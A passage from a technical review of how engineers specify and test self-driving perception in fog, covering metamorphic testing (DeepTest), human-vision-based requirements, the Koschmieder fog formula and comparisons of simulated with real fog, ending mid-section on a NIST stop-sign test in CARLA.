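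The team used these costs to guide falsification of two simple driving systems in 200 common traffic situations and 27 based on California collision reports. Depending on the system and the type of scenario, between 77 and 99 per cent of runs broke at least one rule. Because so many runs failed, the cost is more informative than the number of failures. It ranges from 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (all broken). For one of the systems, it averaged 0.13 in common situations without pedestrians or cyclists and 0.47 in the corresponding near-accidents. The program that generates the common situations lets engineers choose the types of road user, their manoeuvres and their positions relative to the car, but not the weather.

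### DeepTest and steering in fog

A gap is easy to specify in metres, but there is no formula for the right steering angle for a given image. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) avoided the need for one by comparing the steering angles produced for two versions of the same image. This approach, known as metamorphic testing, requires testers to specify only how the output should change when the input changes. Tian, Jana and colleagues specified that adding fog should hardly change the steering angle.

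DeepTest used Photoshop filters to add fog or rain to images from real drives. It also blurred, rotated and brightened images, and searched for combinations of changes that activated more of each network's neurons, on the assumption that this would expose new behaviour. The three networks it tested had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online school Udacity, and each produced only a steering angle.

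The simplest test would demand exactly the same angle for the clear image and its foggy copy. Since small differences are harmless, the team relaxed it:

(human angle − network's angle in fog)² ≤ λ × (average squared error on clear images)

The human angle is the steering angle the driver chose when the camera took the clear image, and λ sets the tolerance. The team mostly reported results for λ = 5. By the paper's figures, that allows one of the networks to be off by about 14 degrees, on a car whose maximum steering angle is 25 degrees.

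Even so, fog produced 4,448 violations and rain 741, according to the paper's tables (its running text swaps the two numbers). One network, Rambo, accounted for 4,112 of the fog violations, against 201 and 135 for the others, so the large total mostly reflects Rambo's behaviour rather than that of steering networks in general. The researchers looked through all 6,339 violations of every kind and judged 130 to be false alarms.

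They also retrained the weakest of the three networks on some of the altered images. Its average squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on foggy images and fell slightly on clear ones. But the same filters produced the foggy images in both the training and test sets, so the result does not show how much the network would improve in real fog.

### Why speed needs a different comparison

DeepTest's comparison suits steering because fog doesn't change the shape of the road. Tian and colleagues wrote that their techniques "should be readily applicable" to braking and acceleration once networks controlled those too. The general method does apply, but without the requirement that the output stay the same, because fog should affect a car's speed.

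On the foggy motorway, where the camera cannot show a stopped vehicle until it is 60 m away, a car must drive at no more than about 96 km/h to stop with 2 m to spare, under the earlier braking assumptions. If engineers required the speed in fog to stay within 5 km/h of the speed in clear air, a car that slowed from 120 km/h to 96 km/h would fail, while one that continued at 120 km/h would pass. If they then retrained the network on its "errors", as Tian and colleagues did for steering, they would be training it not to slow down in fog.

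Later work uses different comparisons for speed and steering. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires the car's speed to fall when the weather changes from sunny to rainy. Steering must stay the same under several other changes, such as a change in the speed of the obstacle ahead. The car that continues at 120 km/h in fog would fail a similar speed rule for fog.

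A comparison specifies the direction of the change in speed but not the amount, so it would still accept a car that slows from 120 to 110 km/h and hits the stopped vehicle at about 53 km/h. To get the amount right, engineers need an absolute rule, such as the 2 m gap, and a scenario in which the fog hides something.

### When simulated behaviour defines what is intended

Specifications can also be derived from observed behaviour. Seshia and colleagues suggest doing this for perception components through specification mining, in which a program examines how a system behaves and infers rules that fit. They consider the result only a "likely specification", good enough for testing a component.

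It is circular to go further and let mined rules define what the car should do. Suppose a program examines 1,000 simulated drives in clear air and infers, as in the earlier motorway example, that the car holds its speed unless it has detected a vehicle within 100 m. The engineers adopt this rule as the intended behaviour and run another 1,000 drives in the same simulator, and the car passes. This test will reveal if a later version of the software starts braking for no reason. But it can't show that the rule is a bad one, because the drives that would count against it are drives in fog, and neither set includes any.

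Adding fog to the simulator is not enough to expose the car's fault if the engineers judge it by a rule mined from its own behaviour. The car would brake too late and crash, yet still satisfy that rule. The engineers need another rule that they did not take from the car's behaviour, such as G (gap > 2 m). The foggy drive satisfies the mined rule but breaks the gap rule, so the two cannot both describe what people want, and few people would give up the gap rule.

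DeepTest is less circular than this because its steering angles came from a human driver on a real road, but the researchers assumed that the same angle is right in fog. They reviewed the cases their oracle had flagged, so they could find false alarms but not failures it had missed. If a speed oracle had wrongly passed a car at 120 km/h, for example, they would not have reviewed that case.

Traffic law is one source of independent rules. *AutoMT* (2025) uses a language model to turn traffic rules into tests of the form "given this road, when this changes, then the car should do that". The changes can include the weather. Translation can weaken a rule. In an example from the model's instructions, the law requires cars to stop at a red light, but the test requires only that the car slow down, so a car that slows from 50 to 40 km/h and drives through the light would pass.

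People can also review the rules. Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with human preferences between pairs of possible drives in 92 scenarios, and the two agreed on about 81 per cent of the pairs. That is close to what one could hope for, because a typical judge agreed with the group about 84 per cent of the time. Some disagreements exposed a fault in the ranking that simulated drives scored by the original rules could not have revealed. When several pedestrians walked up close to the car, the rules ranked swerving to keep a distance higher, while most people wanted the car to hold its course.

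Independent rules and human review do not help if the simulator misrepresents what the car does. Goyal and colleagues describe the simulator as the "ground truth" for their tests. In CARLA, however, weather changes only the camera images and does not affect the other sensors or make the road slippery. If rain reduced a car's braking deceleration from 8 to 5 m/s², its stopping distance from 120 km/h would grow from 86 to about 128 m, but in CARLA it would stay the same. Interfuser crashed in 69 of 432 drives at noon in clear weather and in 62 of 432 at night in heavy rain. More drives in CARLA could not show whether Interfuser copes that well with rain or whether the simulated rain is too easy.

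Measurements from real cars can settle the question, and the runs at GoMentum exposed differences of this kind between simulated and real drives. But such measurements are slow to collect. Eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario with a pedestrian, and another half day to complete about 25 runs.

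## Using human sight as the standard

Engineers can base a rule on human eyesight rather than on the car's own behaviour. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the perception component's decision either. For example, if people still recognise a car in a photo with frost over it, the component should too. Engineers do not have to define a car in pixels to use this rule, but they do need a way to measure how much an image has changed and data on how much change people can tolerate.

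The group first tried the idea on changes that people cannot see. In 2020, Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, added noise to a street photo and ran it through YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. The noise was far too faint to see, according to a standard formula for visibility, but it made the detector mistake a sign for a traffic light and find a car it had missed in the original photo. Fog is different because people can see it and still drive in some of it. The 2022 paper extends the rule to visible changes.

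### Measuring how much an image has changed

The strength setting of an image filter is a poor measure of its effect. Brightening a dark photo can make a car easier to see, while the same setting can hide a car in a photo that is already bright. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the *visual change* from the original image x to the changed image x′:

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

VIF, short for visual information fidelity, is an existing formula that estimates how much of the information in the original a person can still extract from the changed image. A visual change of 0 means that nothing is lost and 1 means that everything is. (Hu and colleagues also set Δv to 0 when the change is invisible or improves the image.)

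A simplified version with a single signal shows how VIF works. It treats the human eye as a channel with some noise of its own. Suppose the detail in an image is 100 times as strong as that noise, measured as variance. A viewer can then extract ½ log₂(1 + 100), or about 3.3 bits. If a filter reduces the contrast to a fraction c of the original, the detail falls to 100c² and VIF becomes

VIF = log₂(1 + 100c²) / log₂(1 + 100)

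Halving the contrast gives a VIF of 0.71 and a visual change of 0.29. Reducing it to 5 per cent gives a visual change of 0.95. The full formula splits the image into patterns of different sizes, allows for added noise as well as lost contrast, and adds up the information over the whole image.

### The two requirements

The *human-tolerated range* is the range of visual change over which people do about as well as on barely changed or unchanged images. It runs from 0 to a threshold that researchers find by experiment. Hu and colleagues use one threshold for correct answers, t_c, and another for consistent answers, t_p.

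*Correctness-preservation* requires the component to be right at least as often on the changed images as on the originals:

m(Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m₀

Here m₀ is its accuracy on the original images, and the left side is its accuracy on all changed images within the range. *Prediction-preservation* requires the component to keep giving the same answer:

s(Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s₀

In this formula, s is the share of images for which the component gives the same answer before and after the change, and s₀ is that share for images with hardly any change. Engineers can check this requirement without knowing the right answers. A component that mistakes a van for a bus in both the clear and the frosty photo has still preserved its prediction.

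Because both requirements compare the component with itself, a useless component can satisfy them. One that answers "no car" to every image is as accurate on frosty images as on clear ones, and its answer never changes. Hu and colleagues illustrate correctness-preservation with a network that passes because it gets one in three images right both before and after a change in brightness. Engineers therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy on clear images. This matters in practice because the haze-removal software in *From Fog to Failure* (2025), which is modelled on human vision, could make a detector worse on clear images. That lowers m₀, which makes correctness-preservation easier to satisfy.

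### What 2,000 people could see

Hu and colleagues chose eight image transformations, mostly by matching them to entries in CV-HAZOP, a checklist of known hazards for computer vision. About 2,000 people, recruited through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and changed images, and five people judged each image. The main experiment produced 80,000 answers, half of them for originals.

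The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point at which people's accuracy, or their consistency, fell by a statistically significant amount. They obtained these thresholds for photos from ImageNet, a large public collection:

| Transformation | Correct answers (t_c) | Consistent answers (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
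| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Shift in red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

For frost, a component must therefore be as accurate across all visual changes up to 0.84 as it is on the original images, and as consistent across all changes up to 0.91 as it is on barely changed images. For contrast, people begin to change some of their answers at 0.28, but their overall accuracy holds until 0.77. This can happen if they correct about as many old mistakes as they make new ones.

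The thresholds are specific to one task and one kind of image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry images, both frost thresholds fell to 0.61. Hu and colleagues accept that the figures do not carry over from one collection to another, but argue that they hold for new images from the same collection. They report that two random subsets, each with 60 per cent of the images, gave much the same curves as the full data. This is weak evidence, because each subset was part of the data it was compared with. A manufacturer would need to repeat the experiment with road images from its own cameras, though 5,000 views of changed images, at 0.2 seconds each, take only about 17 minutes in total.

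### Thirteen models from 2022

None of the 13 pre-trained models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Within the range of frost that human sight tolerates, the ImageNet models lost 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 models lost 1.9 to 5.3 points.

The statistical test accounts for part of this result. In the noise test, ResNet50, a standard network, was right on 99.53 per cent of the original images and 99.08 per cent of the noisy ones. Given the uncertainty the paper reports, it could have passed only by scoring about one percentage point higher on noisy images than on originals, which would put it above 100 per cent. Larger batches of test images would narrow the uncertainty. The CIFAR-10 models that lost several points would fail even so.

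The experiment did expose weaknesses that an existing benchmark had missed. CIFAR-10-C applies each transformation at five preset strengths, and for JPEG compression these cover less than the human-tolerated range. A model called RLAT came first out of seven on that part of the benchmark, with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Over the full range that people tolerate, its accuracy was 94.4 per cent and it came fifth. (Some of the other changes in ranking that the paper reports rest on differences of about a tenth of a percentage point, too small to mean much.)

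### Newer models and object detection

The same group later compared people with 21 models over the whole scale of visual change, from 0 to 1. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, used 14 transformations, again without fog, and 7,718 participants, who chose among 16 categories instead of two. They plotted accuracy against visual change for people and for each model, and calculated

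human-relative score = 1 − (area by which people are ahead) / (area under the human curve)

A score of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as people at every level of change, and no model reached it. A standard network scored 0.52 for frost, and 0.69 after brief retraining on about 12,000 images. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, came closest to people, and the gap was widest for blur.

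For Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. People handled several similar-looking kinds of noise equally well, but the models handled some better than others. A human threshold therefore can't show which kinds of noise a particular network handles poorly. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current networks can do. The method still applies to any network because it uses only the network's outputs.

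Deciding whether a photo contains a car is much easier than a car's actual task, which is to find every vehicle and say where it is. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split object detection into locating an object and classifying it once located, so that

precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of classifying what was located

Locating and classifying each have their own requirement and their own human data. The researchers prove that a detector that satisfies both requirements also satisfies the combined one, though the reverse may not hold. Two detectors with the same overall score of 0.39 for finding people had different strengths. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first satisfied the locating requirement to a degree of 0.77 and the classifying requirement to 0.84, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73.

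Separating location from classification matters for braking, since a car should stop for a large object in its lane even if it cannot tell a van from a lorry. According to *Reliability Requirements*, a supplement to DecompoVision, the combined requirement uses the smallest of the thresholds for the parts. If people could locate objects up to a visual change of 0.8 but classify them only up to 0.6, the combined requirement would end at 0.6. The separate requirement for locating would still apply up to 0.8, and braking engineers should keep it. The published tests used frost and brightness.

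### Building a requirement for fog

In 2020, Hu and colleagues listed fog among the changes that a requirement could cover, but none of their experiments with people includes it. The steps would be the same as for frost. The first step, which Hu, Marsso and colleagues describe on a poster about the 2022 work, is to turn a description of a hazardous situation into an image transformation. For the foggy motorway, this is a filter that adds fog of adjustable density to clear road images. Researchers would make about 1,000 pairs of images with random densities, ask people whether there is a vehicle ahead, sort the answers by visual change and find the two thresholds. They would then test the perception component on foggy images within those thresholds.

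In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) increased the strength of synthetic fog, rain, snow and difficult lighting until each of four detectors first failed. Averaged over seven conditions, Faster R-CNN failed at 71.9 per cent of full strength and two YOLO models at about 43 per cent. These figures rank the detectors but do not show whether 43 per cent is enough for driving. A human threshold would provide a standard for judging that. Pettersen and Zhu call human ability an "implicit baseline" for self-driving cars, but consider it hard to quantify because people and machines fail in different ways.

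VIF suits changes that only weaken detail or add noise within each small area of the image. Fog largely fits this description, because neighbouring pixels usually show things at similar distances. But fog weakens detail in distant objects far more than in near ones, and the visual change measure, Δv, does not show this difference because it combines the whole image into a single number.

If the visibility is 100 m, a car 20 m ahead keeps 55 per cent of its contrast, and one 90 m ahead keeps 7 per cent. The simplified formula gives a visual change of about 0.25 for the near car and 0.92 for the distant one. With a typical lens, a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high covers only about 330 of the image's 600,000 pixels at 90 m, so fog could hide it completely with almost no effect on the overall score. The score depends mainly on how much of the visible detail is close to the camera.

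If researchers sorted foggy images by this score, they would put easy and hard images in the same group, and the threshold would depend on the distances they happened to choose. If most cars in the experiment were nearby, people would do well even in thick fog, and the component would have to find distant cars that no person could see. The threshold would be low if most cars were distant, and the requirement would stop applying in fog where people can still see a car at 20 m.

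Experiments on people and on machines both suggest that it matters where in a scene contrast is lost. Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, used a driving simulator to compare realistic fog with an equal loss of contrast at all distances. People underestimated their speed when the loss was uniform and overestimated it when distant objects lost more contrast, as in real fog. It would therefore be unwise to apply the contrast thresholds from the 2022 experiment to fog. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested drone detection in synthetic fog and found that performance was consistently lower when the fog was concentrated where most of the drones were than when it was uniform.

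One remedy is to calculate the visual change only for the area around each vehicle. A simpler one is to drop Δv for fog and require that, at each visibility, the component detect vehicles at least as far away, in metres, as people can. Engineers could find that distance with the same kind of experiment, sorting the images by visibility and distance. The planner could also use the result directly, because it depends on how far ahead the component is reliable, which a score between 0 and 1 for the whole image does not show.

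### How good a standard people are

A human baseline is attractive mainly because it gives engineers a minimum that does not come from the component or its training data. The researcher Chaz Firestone, quoted by Hu, Marsso and colleagues, says a trustworthy model "should at least reach human performance". This minimum is hard to dispute because road signs, brake lights and lane markings are designed for human eyes, and other drivers expect a car to react to what they can see.

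Human sight is not a complete standard for safety, though, because neither requirement applies beyond the human-tolerated range. If fog hides a stopped lorry from people as well, a component that reports an empty road violates neither requirement. A driver in the same fog would notice that they couldn't see the road and could slow down. The experiments do not capture this ability, because participants had to answer "car" or "not car", with no option for "I can't tell". For fog, engineers should add that option and require the component to report how far it can see.

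The time limit is another weakness. Hu and colleagues allowed 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with a network fair, but a driver can watch the road for several seconds and see things move. Thresholds based on a glance may therefore require less than an attentive driver achieves.

People's driving in fog is a worse standard for a vision system than their eyesight. According to *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* (2021), the accident rate is much higher in fog than in clear weather, and drivers more often follow too closely and go too fast. The paper adds that people tend to overestimate distances in fog, so a component that copied their judgement would report a stopped car as farther away than it is. The evidence on speed is mixed. In an experiment by Pretto and colleagues, drivers slowed down in realistic fog. Culham (2012), commenting on that experiment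 in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, cites statistics suggesting that fog doubles the risk of an accident, and recalls an 87-vehicle pile-up on a Canadian motorway in 1999. These findings are compatible, since a driver may slow down and still be going too fast to stop in time.

A machine can also have information that people lack. In the earlier simulator example, with a visibility of 60 m, the dark vehicle still differs from its background by nearly 2 brightness levels at 90 m. A person would probably miss a difference that small, but a good camera might record it. Most self-driving cars also have radar or laser scanners (lidar), though these do not remove the problem. *Recovering the Unseen* (2019) notes that in fog, cameras lose contrast and lidar loses some of its measured points. Even so, if a car's sensors together can detect a stopped vehicle at 90 m,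 it makes no sense to accept a miss at 70 m just because a person would have missed it too.

Engineers can derive a stricter standard from the driving task. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software keeps track of a detected object until the vision component misses it in nine consecutive images. By the paper's calculation, five more consecutive misses lead to a crash. A component that misses the vehicle in 14 consecutive images out of 1,000 can thus cause a crash even though it is right 98.6 per cent of the time. If the same 14 misses are spread out, the software keeps tracking the vehicle and the car does not crash. The requirements of Hu and colleagues do not distinguish between the two cases, because they count correct answers regardless of order.

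The task also sets a speed limit for each detection distance. If the car detects stopped vehicles at only 30 m, rather than the 60 m in the earlier example, the limit falls from 96 km/h to about 63 km/h. As long as the car stays within this limit, poor vision slows it down but doesn't make it likely to hit what is ahead. The human baseline is still useful, because a car that sees much less than the drivers around it would have to travel at 63 km/h while they approach from behind at 96 km/h.

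## How fog is simulated and how far the simulation can be trusted

Engineers rarely have foggy recordings of the scenes they want to test, so they usually add fog to clear images. Most fog simulators use the same formula, which goes back to Harald Koschmieder's work in 1924. The formula describes fog with a number that engineers can include in a specification, and they can use the formula to work out how fast a car can safely drive. There is little evidence on whether a perception component behaves the same in fog simulated this way as it does on a foggy road.

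### The fog formula

Light from a stopped vehicle passes through many thin layers of fog on its way to the camera. In each layer, water droplets deflect a little of this light away from the camera and some daylight towards it. This added daylight, called *airlight*, makes fog look white or grey.

The *extinction coefficient*, β, is the rate, per metre, at which fog removes light travelling from an object to the camera. If L is the brightness of the light entering a layer, A the brightness of the airlight and Δs the thickness of the layer, the brightness changes by

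ΔL = β × (A − L) × Δs

Each layer therefore closes the same small fraction of the gap between L and A. After d metres, the fraction of the gap that remains is

t = exp(−βd)

and the camera receives

observed light = object light × t + airlight × (1 − t)

For a black vehicle, the object light is 0, so the camera receives A × (1 − t) from the vehicle and A from the fog behind it. The contrast between them, as a share of A, is exactly t. At the visibility V, it has fallen to 5 per cent, so exp(−βV) = 0.05 and

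V = −ln(0.05) / β ≈ 3 / β

Meteorologists use the word "fog" when visibility is below 1 km, which means a β of at least 0.003 per metre.

### How fast the car can drive

Suppose a car is travelling on the motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Fog often leaves the road damp, so assume that the car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² used in earlier examples. It covers 15 m in the half-second before the brakes take hold and 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m while braking, so it needs 90 m to stop.

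If the visibility is 100 m, β is 0.03 and a black vehicle 90 m ahead keeps exp(−2.7), or 7 per cent, of its contrast. If the visibility is 50 m, it keeps only 0.5 per cent. To stop within 50 m, the car's speed v has to satisfy

0.5v + v² / 12 ≤ 50

which limits it to 21.7 m/s, or about 78 km/h. The same calculation for other visibilities gives these limits:

| Visibility | β per metre | Contrast left at 90 m | Highest speed for stopping within the visibility |
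|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.03 | 7% | 114 km/h |
| 75 m | 0.04 | 3% | 98 km/h |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 0.5% | 78 km/h |
| 30 m | 0.10 | 0.01% | 58 km/h |

These speeds are too high to avoid hitting many real vehicles, because few are black. A grey car half as bright as the fog starts with half the contrast of a black one. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, its contrast falls to 5 per cent at 77 m, compared with 100 m for a black car. If the self-driving car needs 5 per cent contrast to detect the grey car, then at 108 km/h it brakes too late and hits the grey car at about 45 km/h. A white truck as bright as the fog has no contrast at any distance, though its wheels and shadow may still be visible.

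The 5 per cent threshold is also a convention based on human sight. A network might need higher or lower contrast, and engineers can find out only by testing it in fog.

### Adding fog to a clear photograph

To apply the formula to a photograph, a simulator needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows, the brightness and colour of the airlight, and a value for β. Nothing in the scene moves, so the rectangles people drew around the vehicles in the clear photo are still correct for the foggy copy, and reusing them saves a great deal of work.

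*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) introduced the best-known result, Foggy Cityscapes. This dataset consists of five foggy versions of an existing collection of street photos, each with its own constant β. The paper also supplied 101 real foggy images for testing.

Real foggy images are scarce for several reasons. Researchers cannot choose the density of the fog and seldom have a clear image of the same scene, according to *FogDrive* (2026), which describes a dataset made in the CARLA simulator. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) reports that real datasets also tend to lack visibility measurements, so it adds fog with visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m to KITTI, an older set of road recordings. Mohamed and Huang (2026) observe in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that there is also less to photograph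 because fewer people go out in fog.

Distance is the hardest input to get right. Mohamed and Huang tried a program that fills in the gaps between lidar measurements, but it placed parts of the sky 40 to 50 m away. With a visibility of 100 m, about a quarter of the original sky would show through the fog there, when almost none should. They switched to a network that estimates distances from the photo alone. It correctly put the sky thousands of metres away, but its average error on measured objects was 15 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the first program. At 90 m, a 15 per cent error changes the remaining contrast from 7 per cent to either 4.5 or 10 per cent, depending on its direction.

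Foggy Cityscapes also has distance errors. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) describes two: the fog often fails to change sharply at the edge between a near object and a far one, and surface textures show up in the fog. The paper reduces both errors using the outlines of labelled objects. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids these errors by adding fog to computer-generated street scenes, where every distance is known exactly, but the streets are artificial.

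Simulators that copy the colour of the airlight from a clear sky produce bluish fog, whereas real fog is close to neutral grey. Mohamed and Huang examined more than 2,000 real foggy daytime images from two collections, ACDC and Bijelic and colleagues' Seeing Through Fog, and found that the airlight's red, green and blue values were nearly equal. Its average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.64 in one collection and 0.86 in the other, so no single value suits every foggy day.

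Researchers also use words for fog density inconsistently. In *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026), "light fog" has a β of 0.03, or a visibility of 100 m. The thickest of the three fog levels in *SynFog* (2024), a dataset for training software that removes fog from images, has a visibility of 150 m. A requirement to cope with "light fog" could therefore be stricter than one to cope with "dense fog". Engineers should state the visibility in metres.

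### What the formula leaves out

The usual version of the formula assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere, but real fog often comes in banks. Suppose the car drives at 108 km/h through clear air into a bank with a visibility of 50 m, and a black vehicle has stopped 60 m inside it. The vehicle's contrast does not reach 5 per cent until the car is 10 m into the bank, with 50 m left. Even if it detects the vehicle at that moment, the car hits it at about 79 km/h. A simulator with uniform fog cannot reproduce this drive, because it applies the same visibility to the whole road. More advanced simulators let β vary from place to place. The people who judged images for *Into the Fog* (2024) found uneven fog more realistic in videos, although they had preferred uniform fog in still photos.

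The formula also assumes that the airlight comes evenly from the sky, but at night it comes from headlights and street lamps. A car's own headlights light up the fog in front of it, and every other lamp has a halo, but the formula only darkens the picture. *SynFog* includes a set of scenes with street lamps and car lights for this reason.

Droplets can also settle on the lens. They blur or distort part of the image regardless of how far away the object is, so raising β does not reproduce this effect. In CARLA, droplets on the camera are part of the rain setting, not the fog setting.

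The formula describes light, but a stored image contains pixel values, which a camera computes from the light using an exposure setting and a curve that brightens dark areas. For simplicity, the earlier simulator example applied the formula directly to the pixel values. Its vehicle was at level 40 against a background at level 200, so with 7 per cent of the contrast left, this method gives a difference of 11 levels. Converting the values to light with a typical curve, adding the fog and converting back gives a difference of only 6, so the shortcut makes the vehicle nearly twice as distinct as it should be. A real camera would probably also change its exposure in fog.

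*SynFog* deals with this by simulating the whole process from the light in the scene to the finished image. In *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026), a study of removing fog from images, researchers photographed a display through a small box of theatrical fog. They declined to calculate an extinction coefficient from the photos because they had not calibrated the camera's response or exposure.

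### Detectors in simulated and real fog

Mohamed and Huang ran the largest recent experiment on whether training on simulated fog helps in real fog. They added fog to 270,000 clear images from the Waymo Open Dataset and trained a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. One training set had a visibility of 150 m throughout, and the other mixed five visibilities from 50 to 300 m. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms.

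In simulated fog with a visibility of 150 m, both detectors scored 0.319, although only one had trained entirely on that visibility. Variety also appeared to save data. In three out of four comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between a detector trained on 75 per cent of the mixed set and one trained on the whole fixed set. (With three training runs for each, they could easily have missed a small difference.)

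Mohamed and Huang then tested the detectors on 1,140 real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog:

| Training images | Score in real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear weather only | 0.065 |
| Simulated fog, 150 m | 0.063 |
| Simulated fog, 50 to 300 m | 0.059 |

The detector trained without fog did best, and the one trained on the most varied fog did worst. Adding fog from a second simulator, Multifog KITTI, didn't help either. The score was 0.060 with or without fog in the training images.

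All three scores are very low, and fog is not the only cause. The clear-weather detector scored about 0.33 on clear Waymo images, but the real foggy images came from a different region and a different camera, so it might have done badly there even in clear weather. Testing it on clear images from the same collection would separate the effect of fog from the effect of the new region and camera. Without that test, the experiment shows that simulated fog did not prepare the detector for these particular foggy images, but not that simulated fog is useless in general.

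Training on real fog worked much better. A detector trained on about 800 of the real images scored 0.255 on the roughly 170 images set aside for testing. Some of that gain must come from learning the region and the camera. Training on simulated Waymo fog first and real fog second lowered the score slightly, to between 0.245 and 0.249. With a learning rate ten times as high in the second round, the score rose to between 0.257 and 0.261.

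The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 0.0117 over training on real fog alone, but that gain came with Multifog KITTI. The best gain with the researchers' own simulator was 0.0057. Part of this small gain may come from tuning, because the researchers compared training speeds on the test images but kept the original speed for the detector trained only on real fog.

Some reported improvements come entirely from simulated fog. They may be real, but they are weak evidence of improvement on the road. *FogDrive* reports that training on several fog densities beats training on one, the opposite of what Mohamed and Huang found in real fog. It also reports that detectors do better when trained on foggy images than when other software removes the fog first. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* reports that a method that adds fog to Waymo images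 improved recall, the share of objects found, by about 15 per cent.

Simulated fog has transferred better to real fog for lidar than for cameras. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so at 90 m in fog with a visibility of 100 m, only about 0.5 per cent of the light from a reflecting object survives. Droplets also reflect some of the pulse. For each measured point, the simulator compares the weakened reflection from the object with the reflection from the fog and keeps the stronger one. If the fog's reflection is stronger, the simulator moves the point closer to the car, to a place where there is no object. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) found that training on this simulated data improved several detectors in real dense fog. Lidar may transfer better because each point has only a position and a strength, so the simulator has fewer details to get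 wrong than with a photograph.

### The same pedestrians in two kinds of fog

A fair comparison needs the same scene in both kinds of fog. Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, came close to this in a French test hall that can be filled with fog on demand. They built a street scene with a parked car, trees and traffic signs, and filmed 100 people walking through it in clear air and in artificial fog. Then they used the formula to add fog of the same visibility to the clear recordings. They used the YOLOv3 detector to look for pedestrians in both sets of foggy recordings, and scored it from 0 to 1 on how well it found people while avoiding false alarms.

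| Condition | Detector's score |
|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.65 |
| Fog in the hall, visibility about 23 m | 0.56 |
| Formula fog, constant visibility of 23 m | 0.51 |
| Formula fog, visibility as measured during filming | 0.50 |

Segonne and Duthon describe the gap between the two kinds of fog as around 10 per cent of the score, but a simulator needs to reproduce how much harm the fog does. The fog in the hall lowered the score by 0.09 and the formula fog lowered it by 0.14 or 0.15, so the formula exaggerated the harm by more than half. Using the visibility measured at each moment did not help.

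The researchers suspect that the simulated fog was too thick because of how they estimated the airlight, which they took from the brightest tenth of the pixels in each image. In another scene, the same way of estimating brightness could make the fog too thin, so the simulator can't be relied on to err on the safe side. Engineers who find that a car does well in simulated fog would not know whether that fog was too thick or too thin.

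Small changes in visibility affected the detector's score about as much as the kind of fog did. In the hall, the detector scored 0.50 at a visibility of 19 to 21 m and 0.64 at 24 to 26 m. If a test report gives only a rough visibility, the score could vary within that range by more than it differs between fog in the hall and fog from the formula. In the densest fog, with a visibility of 10 m, the score fell to 0.08, and the researchers had to use a thermal camera to mark where the pedestrians were.

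The hall is too short for a motorway test, since the farthest path was only about 18 m from the camera. In the formula, contrast depends on distance divided by visibility, so a pedestrian at 18 m with a visibility of 23 m loses as much contrast as one at 90 m with a visibility of 115 m. But the nearer pedestrian is five times as tall in the image. The experiment therefore tested the detector on people who looked pale, but not on people who also looked tiny. The fog was also artificial, so a comparison with natural fog is still missing.

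Segonne and Duthon show how to check a simulator by running the same detector on matched scenes and comparing the scores. In the conclusions of *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, they say it is urgent to check simulators of this type against real data before anyone uses them as proof for certification.

### A stop sign in CARLA's fog

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how fog combines with other difficulties. They had a simulated car approach a stop sign in CARLA at 48 km/h while five detectors each gave a confidence that the sign was there. To pass, the detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, its stopping distance, and stay above that level.

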